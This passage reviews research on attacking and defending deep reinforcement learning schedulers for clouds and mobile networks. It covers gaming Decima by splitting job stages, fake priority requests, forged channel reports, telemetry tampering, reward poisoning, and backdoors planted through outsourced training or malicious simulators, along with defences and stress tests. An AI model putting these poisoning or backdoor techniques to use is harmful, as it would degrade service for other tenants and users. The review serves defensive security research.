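The most direct work on cluster schedulers comes from Sydney, where Zhang, Wang and Zomaya began it with the conference paper *Adversarial Attacks in a Deep Reinforcement Learning based Cluster Scheduler* (2020). Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning and Job Scheduling in Clusters* (2021), showed that a user could get more resources and earlier dispatch by following the gradient to change a job's features or dependency structure. To calculate a gradient, the user needs a copy of the network or a good substitute, which few tenants would have.

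Zhang, Wang and Zomaya (2022), in *Multi-level Explanation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Scheduling*, attacked Decima, a scheduler for Spark jobs made up of dependent stages. They trained it on database benchmark queries for more than 3,000 episodes, each with 100 jobs and 15 executors, and then fitted simpler models to its decisions to find out what it favoured. In about 89% of cases, Decima gave a free executor to a job that the executor was already local to, which avoids a start-up delay. Otherwise, it tended to prefer jobs with a small stage ready to run.

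A tenant can exploit that preference. A stage consists of many copies of the same task, each working on a different part of the data, so the job's owner can split one stage into two by dividing its data. In one example, Zhang and colleagues split a stage of 13 tasks into one with a single task and one with 12. The job did the same work alongside the same background jobs but finished 8.7% faster. They attribute the speedup to the single task being small enough for Decima to start early. The executor that ran it was then local to the job, so the job's other tasks had a better chance of using it next.

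The researchers repeated the test with ten jobs. Nine finished sooner, and the average reduction in completion time was 11.3%. If splitting were equally likely to help or hurt, nine or more of ten jobs would improve only about 1% of the time. The effect is therefore probably real, unless the researchers happened to pick jobs that were easy to split well.

The attacker needs to know only that Decima favours small stages, and could plausibly discover this by submitting the same job in several forms. Every number in the altered job's description is true, so a provider that compared declarations with actual use would find nothing wrong, though the same check would catch the owner of job A in the toy example.

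Zhang and colleagues warn that other tenants' background jobs may slow down, but they report only the gains for the altered jobs. They also tested only Decima, so the result shows that a tenant can game Decima, but not that Decima is easier to game than the rules it might replace. A hand-written rule that starts the smallest stage first would presumably favour the single task too. The gain may not last, because if every tenant split stages, none would have much of an advantage and the scheduler would have more stages to handle.

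### Training on altered jobs

The usual reply to such attacks is adversarial training, in which the scheduler practises on altered observations. In its standard form, training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ) ]

L now measures how badly the scheduler performs. The inner part searches for the most damaging change δ to each observation x, within the limit ε. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage. The two parts alternate, because the change that was most damaging under the old weights may not be damaging under the new ones.

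Zhang trained a scheduler on deliberately altered jobs. Attacks then succeeded less often, and the altered jobs gained less from those that succeeded. The thesis abstract gives no figures for either reduction or for any loss of ordinary performance. The three researchers continued this work in a journal paper, *Robustness Analysis and Enhancement of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Schedulers* (2023).

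An operator would most want to know how much adversarial training worsens ordinary performance, because the input that an attacker falsifies is often the one that makes the scheduler useful. If training reduced the toy policy's weight on duration from 0.6 to zero, the policy would ignore false durations, but it could no longer run short jobs first. In the earlier example of a 10-second job and a 1-second job, a policy that can't tell them apart and picks at random would average a slowdown of about 3.5, compared with 1.05 for running the short job first. Adversarial training would normally stop well before the weight reached zero, but it still favors reducing the weight on a useful input whenever tenants can falsify that input easily.

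Adversarial training also takes longer than ordinary training. A one-step attack adds at least one gradient calculation for every observation it alters, and a stronger attack takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), notes that adversarial training typically needs substantial computing resources, and that neural networks with state-of-the-art defences may still fail against more sophisticated attacks.

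The choice of training attacks also matters, because a scheduler trained on false durations may not learn to handle split stages. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe* reports that adversarially trained policies were less robust than ordinary ones under what it calls natural attacks. It did not test cluster schedulers, but if something similar happens in scheduling, training could protect a policy against forged job descriptions while making it worse at handling unusual but honest workloads. An operator would need to test the policy under both conditions.

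### Fake requests on a mobile network

Researchers have run more of these experiments on mobile networks than on clouds. A base station has limited radio capacity and decides many times a second which phones may use it. Like a cloud scheduler, it relies on information its users supply.

Shi and Sagduyu (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing*, simulated a base station that divides its capacity into 11 blocks. Each request asks for some blocks and has a priority weight from 1 to 5. A Q-learning policy decides which requests to serve, and the base station receives a request's weight as its reward if it serves the request before the deadline.

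The attacker sends fake requests that claim a high priority, at the same rate as each of the three honest users, so a quarter of all requests are fake. It doesn't have a copy of the scheduler's policy, but it senses how many blocks are free, observes which of its requests the base station serves, and uses Q-learning to choose how many blocks to ask for. Over the last 1,000 time slots of the simulation, the reward from honest requests fell from 1,783 to 523. A simpler attacker that always asked for a single block reduced it to 614, so most of the damage required no learning.

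The base station's total reward rose from 1,783 to 2,593 because the station also earned reward for serving fake requests. An operator who monitored only this reward, which the policy was trained to maximise, would conclude that performance had improved by 45%.

Shi and Sagduyu also attacked three schedulers that don't learn, a comparison that many experiments of this kind leave out:

| Scheduler | Reward without attack | Honest users' reward under attack | Loss |
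|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,783 | 523 | 71% |
| Highest immediate reward | 1,422 | 653 | 54% |
| First come, first served | 1,416 | 429 | 70% |
| Random choice | 1,318 | 483 | 63% |

The learned scheduler performed best of the four without an attack, but under attack it did worse than the rule that takes the highest immediate reward. Shi and Sagduyu explain that the learned policy also considers future rewards, so when it expects more high-priority requests, it tends to refuse honest ones of lower priority. The fake requests exploit this tendency. The learned scheduler still served honest users better than first come, first served did, so on these figures an operator would have no reason to prefer first come, first served.

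The same approach works against satellites that move their beams between areas on the ground according to demand. In *JANUS* (2026), the attacker changes the demand that the scheduler observes, and the scheduler's normal response produces a harmful allocation. The paper treats schedulers that rank areas by a rule and schedulers that learn as vulnerable in the same way, because both use traffic to decide where to provide service. The Yo-Yo attack on autoscalers works similarly.

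### False channel reports

A more sophisticated attack uses the contents of the policy. A base station with several antennas can serve several phones at once on the same frequency if their signals don't interfere too much. To choose a compatible group, it needs to know how signals travel between each phone and its antennas (channel state information). Phones either report this information or send a reference signal from which the base station estimates it. A hostile phone can falsify the report or distort the signal. In *FGGM*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2025) attacked a scheduler that uses the resulting information without checking it.

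This scheduler serves at most four of eight phones at once, so it chooses among 162 possible groups. Le and colleagues assume that the attackers have obtained the trained policy but don't know the victims' current channel conditions. They call this a grey-box attack because the attackers know the model but only part of its input. The policy contains the average and standard deviation of each input during training, which it uses to put all inputs on a common scale. The attackers use these figures to estimate the range in which a victim's values probably lie.

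The attackers then use a technique from the mathematical verification of neural networks to calculate an upper limit on the score that the network could give any group containing a victim, across all combinations of victim values in the estimated range. They use gradient descent to adjust their own reports and lower this limit. They do the calculation once and send the same false reports from then on. In the main tests, each false value stays within two standard deviations of the average, so a simple check for extreme values would probably miss it.

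When four of eight phones were hostile, a victim's data rate fell from 88.5 to 26.6 megabytes per second, a loss of 70%. A more conventional gradient attack, which tried sample values for the victims instead of covering the whole range, reduced it to 52.3 megabytes per second. When eight of 16 phones were hostile, the loss was 46%. A single hostile phone cut the victims' rate by 9.5% more than random false reports did.

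When half the phones were hostile and sent random reports, the learned scheduler performed only as well as one that picks groups at random. Le and colleagues attribute this to the lack of adversarial training. An attacker could therefore do a lot of damage without access to the policy. The attack that used the policy did more damage and directed it at chosen victims.

In the 16-phone test, the attack didn't change the distribution of proportional fairness, the measure used to calculate the scheduler's reward. This measure is higher when the scheduler serves phones that have had little service so far. But a different index, which compares the phones' long-term data rates directly, fell. An unchanged average therefore doesn't rule out serious harm to individual users. A 2026 stress test of learned schedulers also found an unchanged average, although decisions had changed.

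Le and colleagues argue that the attack keeps working as the victims move, because it covers a range of channel values. Their simulation is a weak test of this because it lasts only half a second (500 one-millisecond slots). The phones move at 2.8 metres per second, so each travels about 1.4 metres. A radio channel can change a lot over that distance, but the simulation provides little evidence about an attack that continues for an hour. They also attacked only the learned scheduler, so the results don't show how well a conventional one would have handled the same false reports.

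### From radio to clouds

The weakness carries over to cloud schedulers because they also rank users against each other, so a tenant can lower a rival's rank without touching the rival's data. An attacker could probably use the policy's stored averages here too, since scaling inputs with such averages is common in reinforcement learning. Someone who obtains a copy of a scheduler may therefore also obtain a summary of its tenants' typical workloads, which would remove some of the uncertainty that makes attacks harder.

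The relevant measure is how much of the policy's observations an attacker supplies, not what share of the cloud's users the attacker represents. DeepRM receives details of only ten waiting jobs, so a tenant who fills five of those places supplies half of the job descriptions, even if the cloud has thousands of other customers. Finding out whether the tenant could use this to cause losses like those of the radio victims would require a test on DeepRM itself.

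The percentages from the radio experiments don't apply to cloud schedulers. Phones in the same group interfere with each other, so a false report about one phone changes the scheduler's estimates of how well the others will perform. Jobs on different machines usually affect each other less. A radio scheduler also makes about a thousand decisions a second, so an attacker gets feedback quickly and almost for free, whereas a cloud tenant may wait minutes for a job to finish and pays for each attempt.

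In the simulation by Shi and Sagduyu, a fake request can claim a high priority weight for free, but a cloud provider can charge for priority and for the capacity a job reserves, which would make a flood of fake jobs expensive. The provider can also measure what each job used and use the result to penalize the account, while a base station has no equally simple way to check a phone's channel report afterward. These measures would do little against a job owner who splits a stage, because the owner pays the normal price for honest work.

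### Tampering with telemetry

An intruder who tampers with telemetry can alter the data the scheduler receives about every tenant. The intruder also does not have to keep a modified job working, because the tampering leaves the jobs unchanged.

In the toy example, such an intruder could leave job A alone and raise B's recorded duration from 4 to 4.5 minutes. B's score then drops to −3.9, below A's −3.8, so A goes first. The intruder could also change both records, to 4.8 minutes for A and 4.2 for B. The scores are then −3.68 and −3.72, and A still goes first. Each record is off by only 0.2 minutes, whereas A's owner, acting alone, had to be off by more than 0.33. B's owner did nothing unusual and notices only a delay.

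The intruder's forged readings also have to agree with each other and with any records the intruder can't reach, such as bills or customers' own measurements. A machine that reports an idle processor and a rapidly growing queue may attract attention.

Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, come closest to testing this route. They attacked a learned policy that allocates radio capacity in O-RAN, an open design for mobile networks in which software from different suppliers can control the equipment. The policy observes transmission rates, signal power, channel quality and queue lengths. They tested the one-step formula and a version that repeats the step up to 1,000 times, recalculating the gradient each time and stopping once the decision changes. In the worst cases, users' data rates fell by 40% and packet delivery by 77.74%. Services that need very short delays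 suffered most.

The attacker in this scenario uses fake phones and jammers to distort the signals that the base station measures. The attack algorithm, however, adds changes directly to the numbers that the policy receives, using the policy network's gradient to choose them. A jammer would control those numbers far less precisely. The losses are therefore probably a better guide to what an intruder inside the telemetry channel could do than to what someone with a radio transmitter could.

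Ergu and colleagues also describe two ways into that channel. One of O-RAN's control interfaces is unencrypted because encryption would disturb its timing, so an attacker can impersonate legitimate equipment. In an earlier experiment that they cite, attackers misled applications by changing data in a controller that the applications shared. Cloud operators also often collect readings from many services in one store. An intruder who can write to that store could mislead a scheduler without gaining access to the scheduler or its model.

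## Experiments that corrupt training

Corrupting a scheduler's training changes its policy, so the scheduler can make bad decisions even on accurate data. An attacker who instead falsifies a trained scheduler's observations has to keep doing so, because the policy returns to its usual decisions once the data are correct.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When the damage appears |
|---|---|---|
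| Reward poisoning | The score that follows an action | Once the policy has learned from the false scores |
| Environment poisoning | What happens after an action, such as how long a job runs in the simulator | Once the policy acts on what it learned there |
| Backdoor | Rewards, environment or finished weights, so that the policy misbehaves after a trigger | Only when the trigger appears, perhaps months after release |

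The categories overlap, since an attacker can use false rewards or an altered simulator to plant a backdoor.

### Controllers that keep learning

Because the Rossi autoscaler continues to learn in service, anyone who can influence its measured costs can keep training it. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker can change only the inputs to a fixed policy, but can change the policy itself if it never stops learning. They cite Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release.

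An attacker may not need to forge a measurement. Suppose a competitor sends traffic to a service that the Rossi autoscaler manages. Each time the autoscaler adds a container, the competitor sends enough extra requests to keep the response time above the target. When the autoscaler removes a container, the competitor stops the extra requests. All the telemetry is accurate, but the table ends up assigning a high cost to adding a container.

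With the 2018 weights, a missed target carries a penalty of 0.98. If a table entry starts at 0.02, the learning rate is 0.1 and, for simplicity, the discount factor is zero, ten updates with this penalty raise the entry to about 0.65. The controller then avoids adding containers in that state, so it has few chances to detect that the attack is over. If it picks one of its five actions at random in 5% of steps, it will try this one only about once in 100 visits to the state. A brief attack could therefore have a long-lasting effect, though this example is hypothetical and a real autoscaler might recover faster.

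*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies a similar danger in agents that adapt during use. The attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of the rewards and can adjust the false values based on the agent's past behaviour.

### A backdoor in a cloud job scheduler

The most direct experiment on a cloud scheduler concerns outsourced training. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume that a customer without the skills or hardware to train a policy pays someone else to do it. The hired trainer can poison some of the data, control the training process and change the rewards.

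Their simulated cloud had ten VMs, five suited to heavy computation and five to reading and writing data. Each run consisted of 1,000 jobs, which arrived at random at an average rate of 10 to 30 per second. The scheduler assigned each job to a VM. It received the job's type and length and the waiting times on nine of the VMs, but no information about the tenth. To compensate for the missing information, the researchers used a recurrent Q-network, which serves the same purpose as the Rossi table but also keeps a memory of earlier observations.

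The backdoor exploits that memory. Its trigger is a pattern across several successive job requests, so no single request reveals it. In one version, the second request is slightly smaller than the first, the third is much larger, and the fourth is somewhat smaller again. An accomplice could send this sequence as an ordinary customer. The researchers tested four such triggers, each four to six requests long.

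The normal reward is the job's running time divided by its response time, which includes any wait, so it is roughly the inverse of the slowdown. Once a trigger is complete, the attacker replaces the reward r with 1 − r for a set number of steps, from three to seven in the main tests. Suppose a job needs 0.1 seconds and the scheduler can choose between an idle VM and one with a 0.4-second queue. Choosing the idle VM normally gives a reward of 1, and choosing the busy one gives 0.2. After the trigger, these rewards become 0 and 0.8, so the policy learns to send jobs to the longer queue.

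Yu and colleagues report that the backdoored scheduler kept 97.8% of normal performance without the trigger, and that the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time with it. Their detailed results average to 97.5% and 97.8% respectively, a negligible difference. The lowest success rate was 91%, for a trigger with an if-then condition, which was harder for the network to learn. In most runs, the disruption lasted almost exactly as long as intended. Response times then quickly returned to normal, although a second trigger did more harm if it came before the scheduler had recovered from the first.

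The success rate counts any drop in performance after a trigger, however small, so it doesn't measure how much other tenants would suffer. The simulated cloud was also lightly loaded. An average job takes 0.1 seconds on a suitable VM, so ten VMs can process about 100 jobs a second, and the main tests used only 10–30% of that capacity. When Yu and colleagues raised the rate to 55 requests a second, or extended the attack to 42 steps, the damage increased. A busy cluster could therefore suffer more damage than the simulated cloud did in the main tests. But seven bad placements would hardly matter in a cloud with thousands of machines, so an attacker there would have to repeat the trigger or design a longer-lasting effect.

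Yu and colleagues also claim that the backdoor is "sustainable", meaning that it survives common defences. They didn't test it against any, and they leave designing defences to future work. A simple check of the request log might catch at least one of the triggers. If that trigger's pattern is based on job lengths, as the set-up implies, it needs a jump in length that would occur in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of honest requests. Its rarity helps prevent accidental activation, but also makes the trigger easier to spot in the log.

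Other tenants can unknowingly interrupt the trigger by submitting jobs between the attacker's requests. If the attacker sends half of all jobs and arrivals are independent, a four-request trigger, once started, has a 1 in 8 chance of arriving unbroken, and a six-request trigger has a 1 in 32 chance. An attacker who sends a tenth of the jobs would complete a four-request trigger about once in 1,000 attempts.

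Sending the jobs in a quick burst improves these odds. If honest tenants send ten requests a second, a 10-millisecond burst avoids interruption about 90% of the time. At 1,000 requests a second, it does so about once in 22,000 attempts. This trigger therefore suits a quiet cluster, or one where each tenant has a separate queue and scheduler.

A different trigger might tolerate interruptions. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) presents printable triggers for attacking robots when the attacker can alter only part of what the policy observes. These triggers outperformed earlier backdoor attacks on a real robot. A tenant has similarly limited control, since it can alter some job descriptions but not the jobs that arrive between them.

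### What theory establishes

Mathematical studies of poisoning examine whether an attacker can force a learner to adopt a chosen policy, and how much tampering this requires. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) analyses an attacker who wants a target policy to outperform every alternative by a set margin in the poisoned environment. If the learner plans from a complete but falsified description of its environment, the attacker can always achieve this by changing the rewards. Achieving it by changing the consequences of actions is harder and may be impossible.

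The calculation is manageable because the attacker needs to compare the target policy only with policies that differ from it in one state. For a table with 1,000 states and five actions, that means 4,000 comparisons instead of 5¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the true rewards and consequences, but not the learner's algorithm. An insider or a simulator's supplier might know these rewards and consequences, but a tenant almost certainly would not. Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze (2020) let the attacker change both in a later version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, and again find that the attack succeeds under mild conditions.

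Limits on the attacker change the answer. Zhang and colleagues studied a Q-learner whose attacker can change each reward by at most Δ. They proved that the learner still finds the best policy eventually if

Δ < (1 − γ) × smallest gap ÷ 2

The gap is the difference in long-run value between the best action in a state and the next best, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and a smallest gap of 0.2, the limit is 0.01. A second theorem gives a level above which the attacker can succeed, which is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for a single target state with the same gap. These two results don't determine whether the attacker can succeed between 0.01 and 0.19.

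An autoscaler like Rossi's would offer little of this protection, because falsifying one response time so that it appears to miss the target changes the cost by 0.98, far above either threshold. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions, but that helps only if the changes an attacker can make don't grow with the gaps.

The guarantee also requires the learning rate to shrink towards zero over time. A controller that has to follow changing demand may keep the rate constant, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

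The speed of an attack depends on the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who can read the learner's table and adjust each false reward to match it can succeed in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states. With a fixed set of false rewards, the number may grow exponentially. The polynomial bound applies only if the attacker targets few states and can change the rewards enough. It also assumes that the attacker fully knows the environment, so it fits a well-placed intruder better than a tenant.

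*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) identifies a "robust region" of falsified costs within which an attacker cannot impose the desired policy. It also gives conditions under which an attacker can impose any policy by falsifying costs in only some states. The paper analyzes attackers who always return the same false cost for the same state and action, which makes the falsification harder to detect.

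Limiting the range of rewards can also help. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that if rewards must stay within a fixed range, an attacker who changes only the rewards or only the actions cannot be guaranteed success. An attacker who changes both can steer any learner in a broad class of efficient algorithms without knowing the environment. The total manipulation required grows with √T, where T is the amount of training. Ignoring constants, that is 100 units over 10,000 steps and 1,000 units over a million, so the average per step falls from 1% of a unit to 0.1%.

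This result is compatible with the claim that reward poisoning always works, because Rakhsha and colleagues don't restrict rewards to a fixed range. It also doesn't rule out the cloud backdoor, even though 1 − r stays between 0 and 1 whenever r does. "Cannot guarantee" means that the attack fails in some environments, and a backdoor has a narrower aim than a complete change of policy. A range check on rewards is still useful because it blocks extreme values, but it would have missed the backdoor.

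Ideally, an operator could test whether a particular scheduler is vulnerable to reward poisoning. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) provides such a test for linear environments, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of a set of features. The test solves an optimisation problem to determine whether an attacker can poison the rewards or the environment is intrinsically robust. If the environment is unknown, the method first estimates it from data. A real cluster may not fit the linear model well, so a finding of robustness would be only as reliable as the approximation.

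### Backdoors through simulators and finished models

Changing the rewards requires access that many attackers lack. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor without changing or even reading the rewards. In this attack, called Daze, the simulator adds a trigger to the observation on a small share of training steps. If the learner takes the attacker's chosen action, the simulation continues from the original state as though the trigger had never appeared. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the learner's next few actions with random ones. Random actions usually lead to poor results, so the learner, trained on the victim's unaltered reward function, learns to take the attacker's action when the trigger appears.

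In a cloud simulator, the trigger could be a job with an unusual combination of resource requests. Unless the policy started that job immediately, the simulator would place the next few jobs at random, which would increase delays, so the policy would learn to give such jobs priority.

Rathbun and colleagues' poisoned policies took the attacker's chosen action 92.4% to 98.5% of the time in three simulated robot tasks, with triggers on 1% of steps. In four Atari games, with triggers on 0.3% of steps, the rate was 97.6% to 99.9%. Ordinary performance changed little, so an acceptance test would be unlikely to expose the attack. One poisoned robot policy scored about 6% below the clean version, and another scored about 11% above. Two poisoned policies also responded to the trigger on real robots.

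The researchers prove that any policy that is optimal in the poisoned simulator will also respond to the trigger as the attacker intends, provided that random actions are worse than good ones. Cloud scheduling generally meets this condition, but random placement does little harm on a nearly idle cluster, so the attack might be weaker there. The experiments do not show that Daze works on a scheduler. In the three simulated robot tasks, the trigger was an artificial flag added to the observation, whereas a scheduler attack would need a trigger that tenants could produce.

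Other attacks target later stages. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes two from 2025. TrojanentRL corrupts the rollout buffer, which stores the experience used to update the policy. InfrectroRL edits the weights of a finished model and needs no training data. The paper also cites a supply-chain attack that plants a backdoor through legitimate interactions with supplied agents or parts of the environment. To detect such attacks, an operator would need to check the simulator and the finished weights as well as the training data.

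### Searching for a backdoor

One way to look for a backdoor is to reconstruct its trigger. BIRD and SHINE, two defences for reinforcement learning, search for inputs that cause abnormal behaviour and then retrain the policy to ignore them. This search is much larger when a scheduler's trigger is spread over several requests. With 20 possible job descriptions, there are 20 single-job triggers, but 160,000 sequences of four jobs and 64 million of six.

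The lead author of the cloud backdoor has since worked on a defence that doesn't need to find the trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the probabilities that a policy assigns to its actions and compare them with records of clean behaviour:

drift = ½ Σ ((p − μ) / σ)²

Here p is the current probability of an action, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that probability in the clean records. The sum covers all actions. If a policy normally gives an action a probability of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a drop to 0.4 adds 3²/2 = 4.5 to the score. When the score stays unusually high for several steps, the system sometimes replaces the policy's action with one that was typical under clean conditions.

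The researchers tested it on games, including one attack with a sequential trigger modelled on the 2022 design. They measured recovery on a scale where 0 is the poisoned policy's performance and 1 is the clean policy's:

| Defence | Recovery from the sequential trigger | Time for preparation and 1,000 test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | 0.981 | 35 minutes |
| SHINE | 0.875 | 6.75 hours |
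| BIRD | 0.737 | 1.32 hours |

In a separate comparison on four single-agent games, BehaviorGuard's monitoring increased the running time of the test episodes by about 18%, from 13.75 to 16.22 minutes. That might be acceptable for a scheduler that makes a few decisions a second, but less so for one that places thousands of jobs.

These results don't show that BehaviorGuard would stop the original cloud backdoor. By default, it intervenes only after five consecutive suspicious steps, and then replaces each action with a probability of one half. Two of the four backdoors in the cloud experiment last three or four steps, so they could finish before the first intervention. The longest lasts seven steps, and BehaviorGuard would replace about 1.5 actions on average, assuming it flags only those seven steps. With a shorter window, it would react faster but cause more false alarms.

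BehaviorGuard's replacement actions are also an obstacle because they come from a list indexed by time step. That may work in a game that unfolds similarly each time, but in a cloud, sending a job to machine 3 may be harmful today even if it was sensible at the same step yesterday. A scheduler could keep the detector but would need a different response to what it detects.

The detector also needs clean records, which a customer with only the supplied model may not have. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that changed conditions may require recalibration, and that they have not tested attackers who try to minimise drift. Cloud workloads change constantly, so the effects of a sales promotion could be mistaken for a backdoor, while recalibrating on poisoned behaviour could make the detector accept it. Rathbun and colleagues raise the related objection that a malicious simulator can't provide the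 clean training data some defences need.

### Training records and limits on tenant data

Retraining in-house would remove the 2022 cloud backdoor, because that attack depends on an outside trainer who changes the rewards. Retraining may be practical for a scheduler as small as DeepRM, although one for a large cloud would probably need much more computing time. The operator would also need clean job logs and a trustworthy simulator, since retraining in a Daze simulator would plant the backdoor again. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or internally developed simulators whose code the operator can inspect. They warn that inspection can miss the attack because it can resemble domain randomisation, the normal practice of varying simulated conditions to make a policy more adaptable.

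A provenance record makes such checks possible. It should identify the job logs, simulator code, reward function, training code and final weights, along with who supplied or changed each one. A cryptographic signature on the weights can reveal an edit made after signing, such as InfrectroRL's, but not a backdoor that was already there when the supplier signed them. With a complete record, another team can repeat the training and compare the resulting policy with the supplied one, but a comparison on ordinary jobs will probably miss a rare trigger.

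For a controller that learns in service, the operator can also limit how much each tenant influences the updates. One option is to keep the live policy fixed, collect new experience separately, and release a retrained policy only after checking the data and testing the result. The controller then adapts more slowly, and fast adaptation may be the reason for using a learning controller. Keeping the live policy fixed would prevent the competitor in the autoscaler example from changing the table within ten steps, but a patient attacker could still contaminate the next training set.

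A cap on each tenant's share of the training data would make contamination harder and could help support a formal guarantee. *COPA* (2022) calculates a lower bound on the total reward of a policy trained on stored data, given a maximum amount of poisoned data. It starts with no poisoning, gradually raises the limit, and searches the additional actions an attacker could cause at each level. The lowest total reward it finds is the bound. If no tenant could supply more than ten units of training data, an operator could calculate a bound for ten poisoned units, which would hold against any single hostile tenant. Someone with five accounts could supply fifty, so the cap has to apply to the customer behind the accounts, whom the provider may not be able to identify.

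## Stress tests with delayed data, shifted workloads and stronger baselines

Late readings or unfamiliar jobs can mislead a scheduler even without an attacker. A stress test creates these conditions and measures how much performance drops. The tester has to run a learned scheduler and the rule it would replace under the same conditions to find out whether the learned scheduler handles them worse, and the answer depends heavily on which rule the tester picks.

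### Nine predictions about three schedulers

Khilji and colleagues tested DeepRM, which packs jobs onto a cluster; Decima, which schedules jobs made of dependent stages; and the Rossi autoscaler. They predicted that each would degrade more than its comparator under each of three perturbations, for nine predictions in total. Before running any perturbed simulation, they recorded each prediction in a timestamped document, with its comparator, measure and statistical test. This practice, called pre-registration, stops researchers from picking whichever comparison supports their case.

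One perturbation made the telemetry ten seconds old, a delay based on figures for Google's Borg. Another made very long jobs more common. Under an exponential distribution, about one job in 22,000 lasts more than ten times the average, but under the heavy-tailed distribution in this test, about one in 160 does. The last was the one-step gradient attack, with a limit of 0.05 on the change to each input. The Rossi autoscaler uses a table and has no gradient, so the attack moved some of its readings into a different band. (For Decima, the researchers used a separate scale of delay and shifted the mix of job sizes towards those in a production trace from Alibaba.)

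Both the learned scheduler and its comparator faced delays and long jobs, but only the learned scheduler was attacked. The comparator kept receiving the true state. Each combination had 30 paired runs, with the same workload for both controllers in each pair. The table gives the comparator's result minus the learned scheduler's, so a positive number means the learned scheduler did better.

| Scheduler and measure | No perturbation | Delay | Heavy-tailed workload | Altered observations |
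|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, average slowdown | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi, cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, average completion time | 3.0% faster | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. Khilji and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the learned schedulers are robust. They are right, partly because a prediction succeeded only if the comparator finished ahead, regardless of how much each scheduler degraded. The Rossi autoscaler was already behind before any perturbation, so two predictions succeeded simply because it stayed behind. DeepRM started ahead, so the predictions about it would have failed even if it had lost nearly all of its lead.

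A learned scheduler's lead over a baseline can also grow while its own performance gets much worse. Suppose a delay raises the learned scheduler's average slowdown from 36 to 100 and the baseline's from 61 to 200. The lead grows from 25 to 100, but the learned scheduler's average slowdown has nearly tripled. An operator would need to know both the absolute loss in performance and how the controller already in use would have performed under the same delay.

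### Rossi's lead under delay

The baseline supplied with the Rossi simulator adds capacity when processor use rises above one threshold and removes it when use falls below another. With ten-second-old readings, it keeps adding copies after an overload has ended because the readings still show it. When the readings later show that the machines are nearly idle, it removes copies until the remaining ones are overloaded. In the simulation, it swung between its minimum and maximum number of copies, and true demand repeatedly reached about three times capacity. It worked with delays of up to two seconds but failed at five seconds or more.

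The Kubernetes autoscaler behaves differently because it ignores small deviations and waits five minutes before removing copies. Khilji and colleagues built an equivalent with a target of 50% processor use and repeated the tests.

| Condition | Rossi's lead over the bundled rule | Rossi's lead over the Kubernetes equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Ten-second delay | +965.1 | +23.0 |
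| Heavy-tailed workload | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Altered readings | −91.0 | −36.8 |

Rossi's advantage under delay fell from 965 to 23 cost units, and even that smaller lead depended on the settings. The researchers tried eight combinations, with targets from 40% to 70% and with or without the five-minute window. Rossi was ahead in three, by at most 62 units, and the Kubernetes equivalent was ahead in the other five.

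In the three conditions without delay, however, the bundled rule cost about 54 units less than the Kubernetes equivalent, probably because it removes unneeded copies sooner. No comparator was the strongest in every condition, so an operator should test the learned controller against the one it would replace, using that controller's actual settings.

An intruder could attack telemetry without forging any readings, by delaying real ones for five or ten seconds. These results suggest that such delays would do far more damage to a simple threshold rule than to the Rossi autoscaler or to Kubernetes with its default safeguards.

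The published Rossi autoscaler keeps learning while it runs, and the re-evaluation reproduced its original results to within 0.4%. Freezing it raised its cost from 204.1 to 608.9, and under delay the frozen copy did worse than the bundled rule by 233.7 units. An operator who freezes the live policy to protect it from poisoning might therefore get much worse ordinary performance. More training before the freeze might narrow the gap, but the study doesn't show by how much.

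DeepRM's lead under delay depends partly on how the researchers simulated the delay. They had each scheduler act on an outdated decision, and when that decision no longer worked, the simulator did nothing for that step. This happened to Tetris*, the hand-written packing rule, in 68.6% of the affected steps. When the simulator instead started the first job that fitted, DeepRM's lead shrank by about 63%, from 196 to roughly 72. A real scheduler would presumably also try another job.

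### Decima's 21% and 3%

The original comparator for Decima was strong. Mao and colleagues measured the 21% improvement in 100 experiments on their Spark cluster, each with a batch of 20 jobs. The best hand-written rule in those experiments divided the executors according to each job's total work T:

share of job i = Tᵢ^α ÷ Σ Tⱼ^α

At α = 0, all jobs get equal shares. At α = −1, smaller jobs get more. For example, if two jobs have 10 and 40 units of work, the smaller one gets 80% of the executors. The researchers searched for the best α separately in each experiment, which an operator couldn't do in advance, and usually found a value close to −1.

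Khilji and colleagues couldn't repeat this comparison because the released code includes the simulator but not the cluster set-up, and its reference evaluation has only simpler baselines. They trained Decima with that code and found it 3.0% faster than the best of these baselines. They describe this baseline as a static division of the executors, although it is named "dynamic_partition" in the code.

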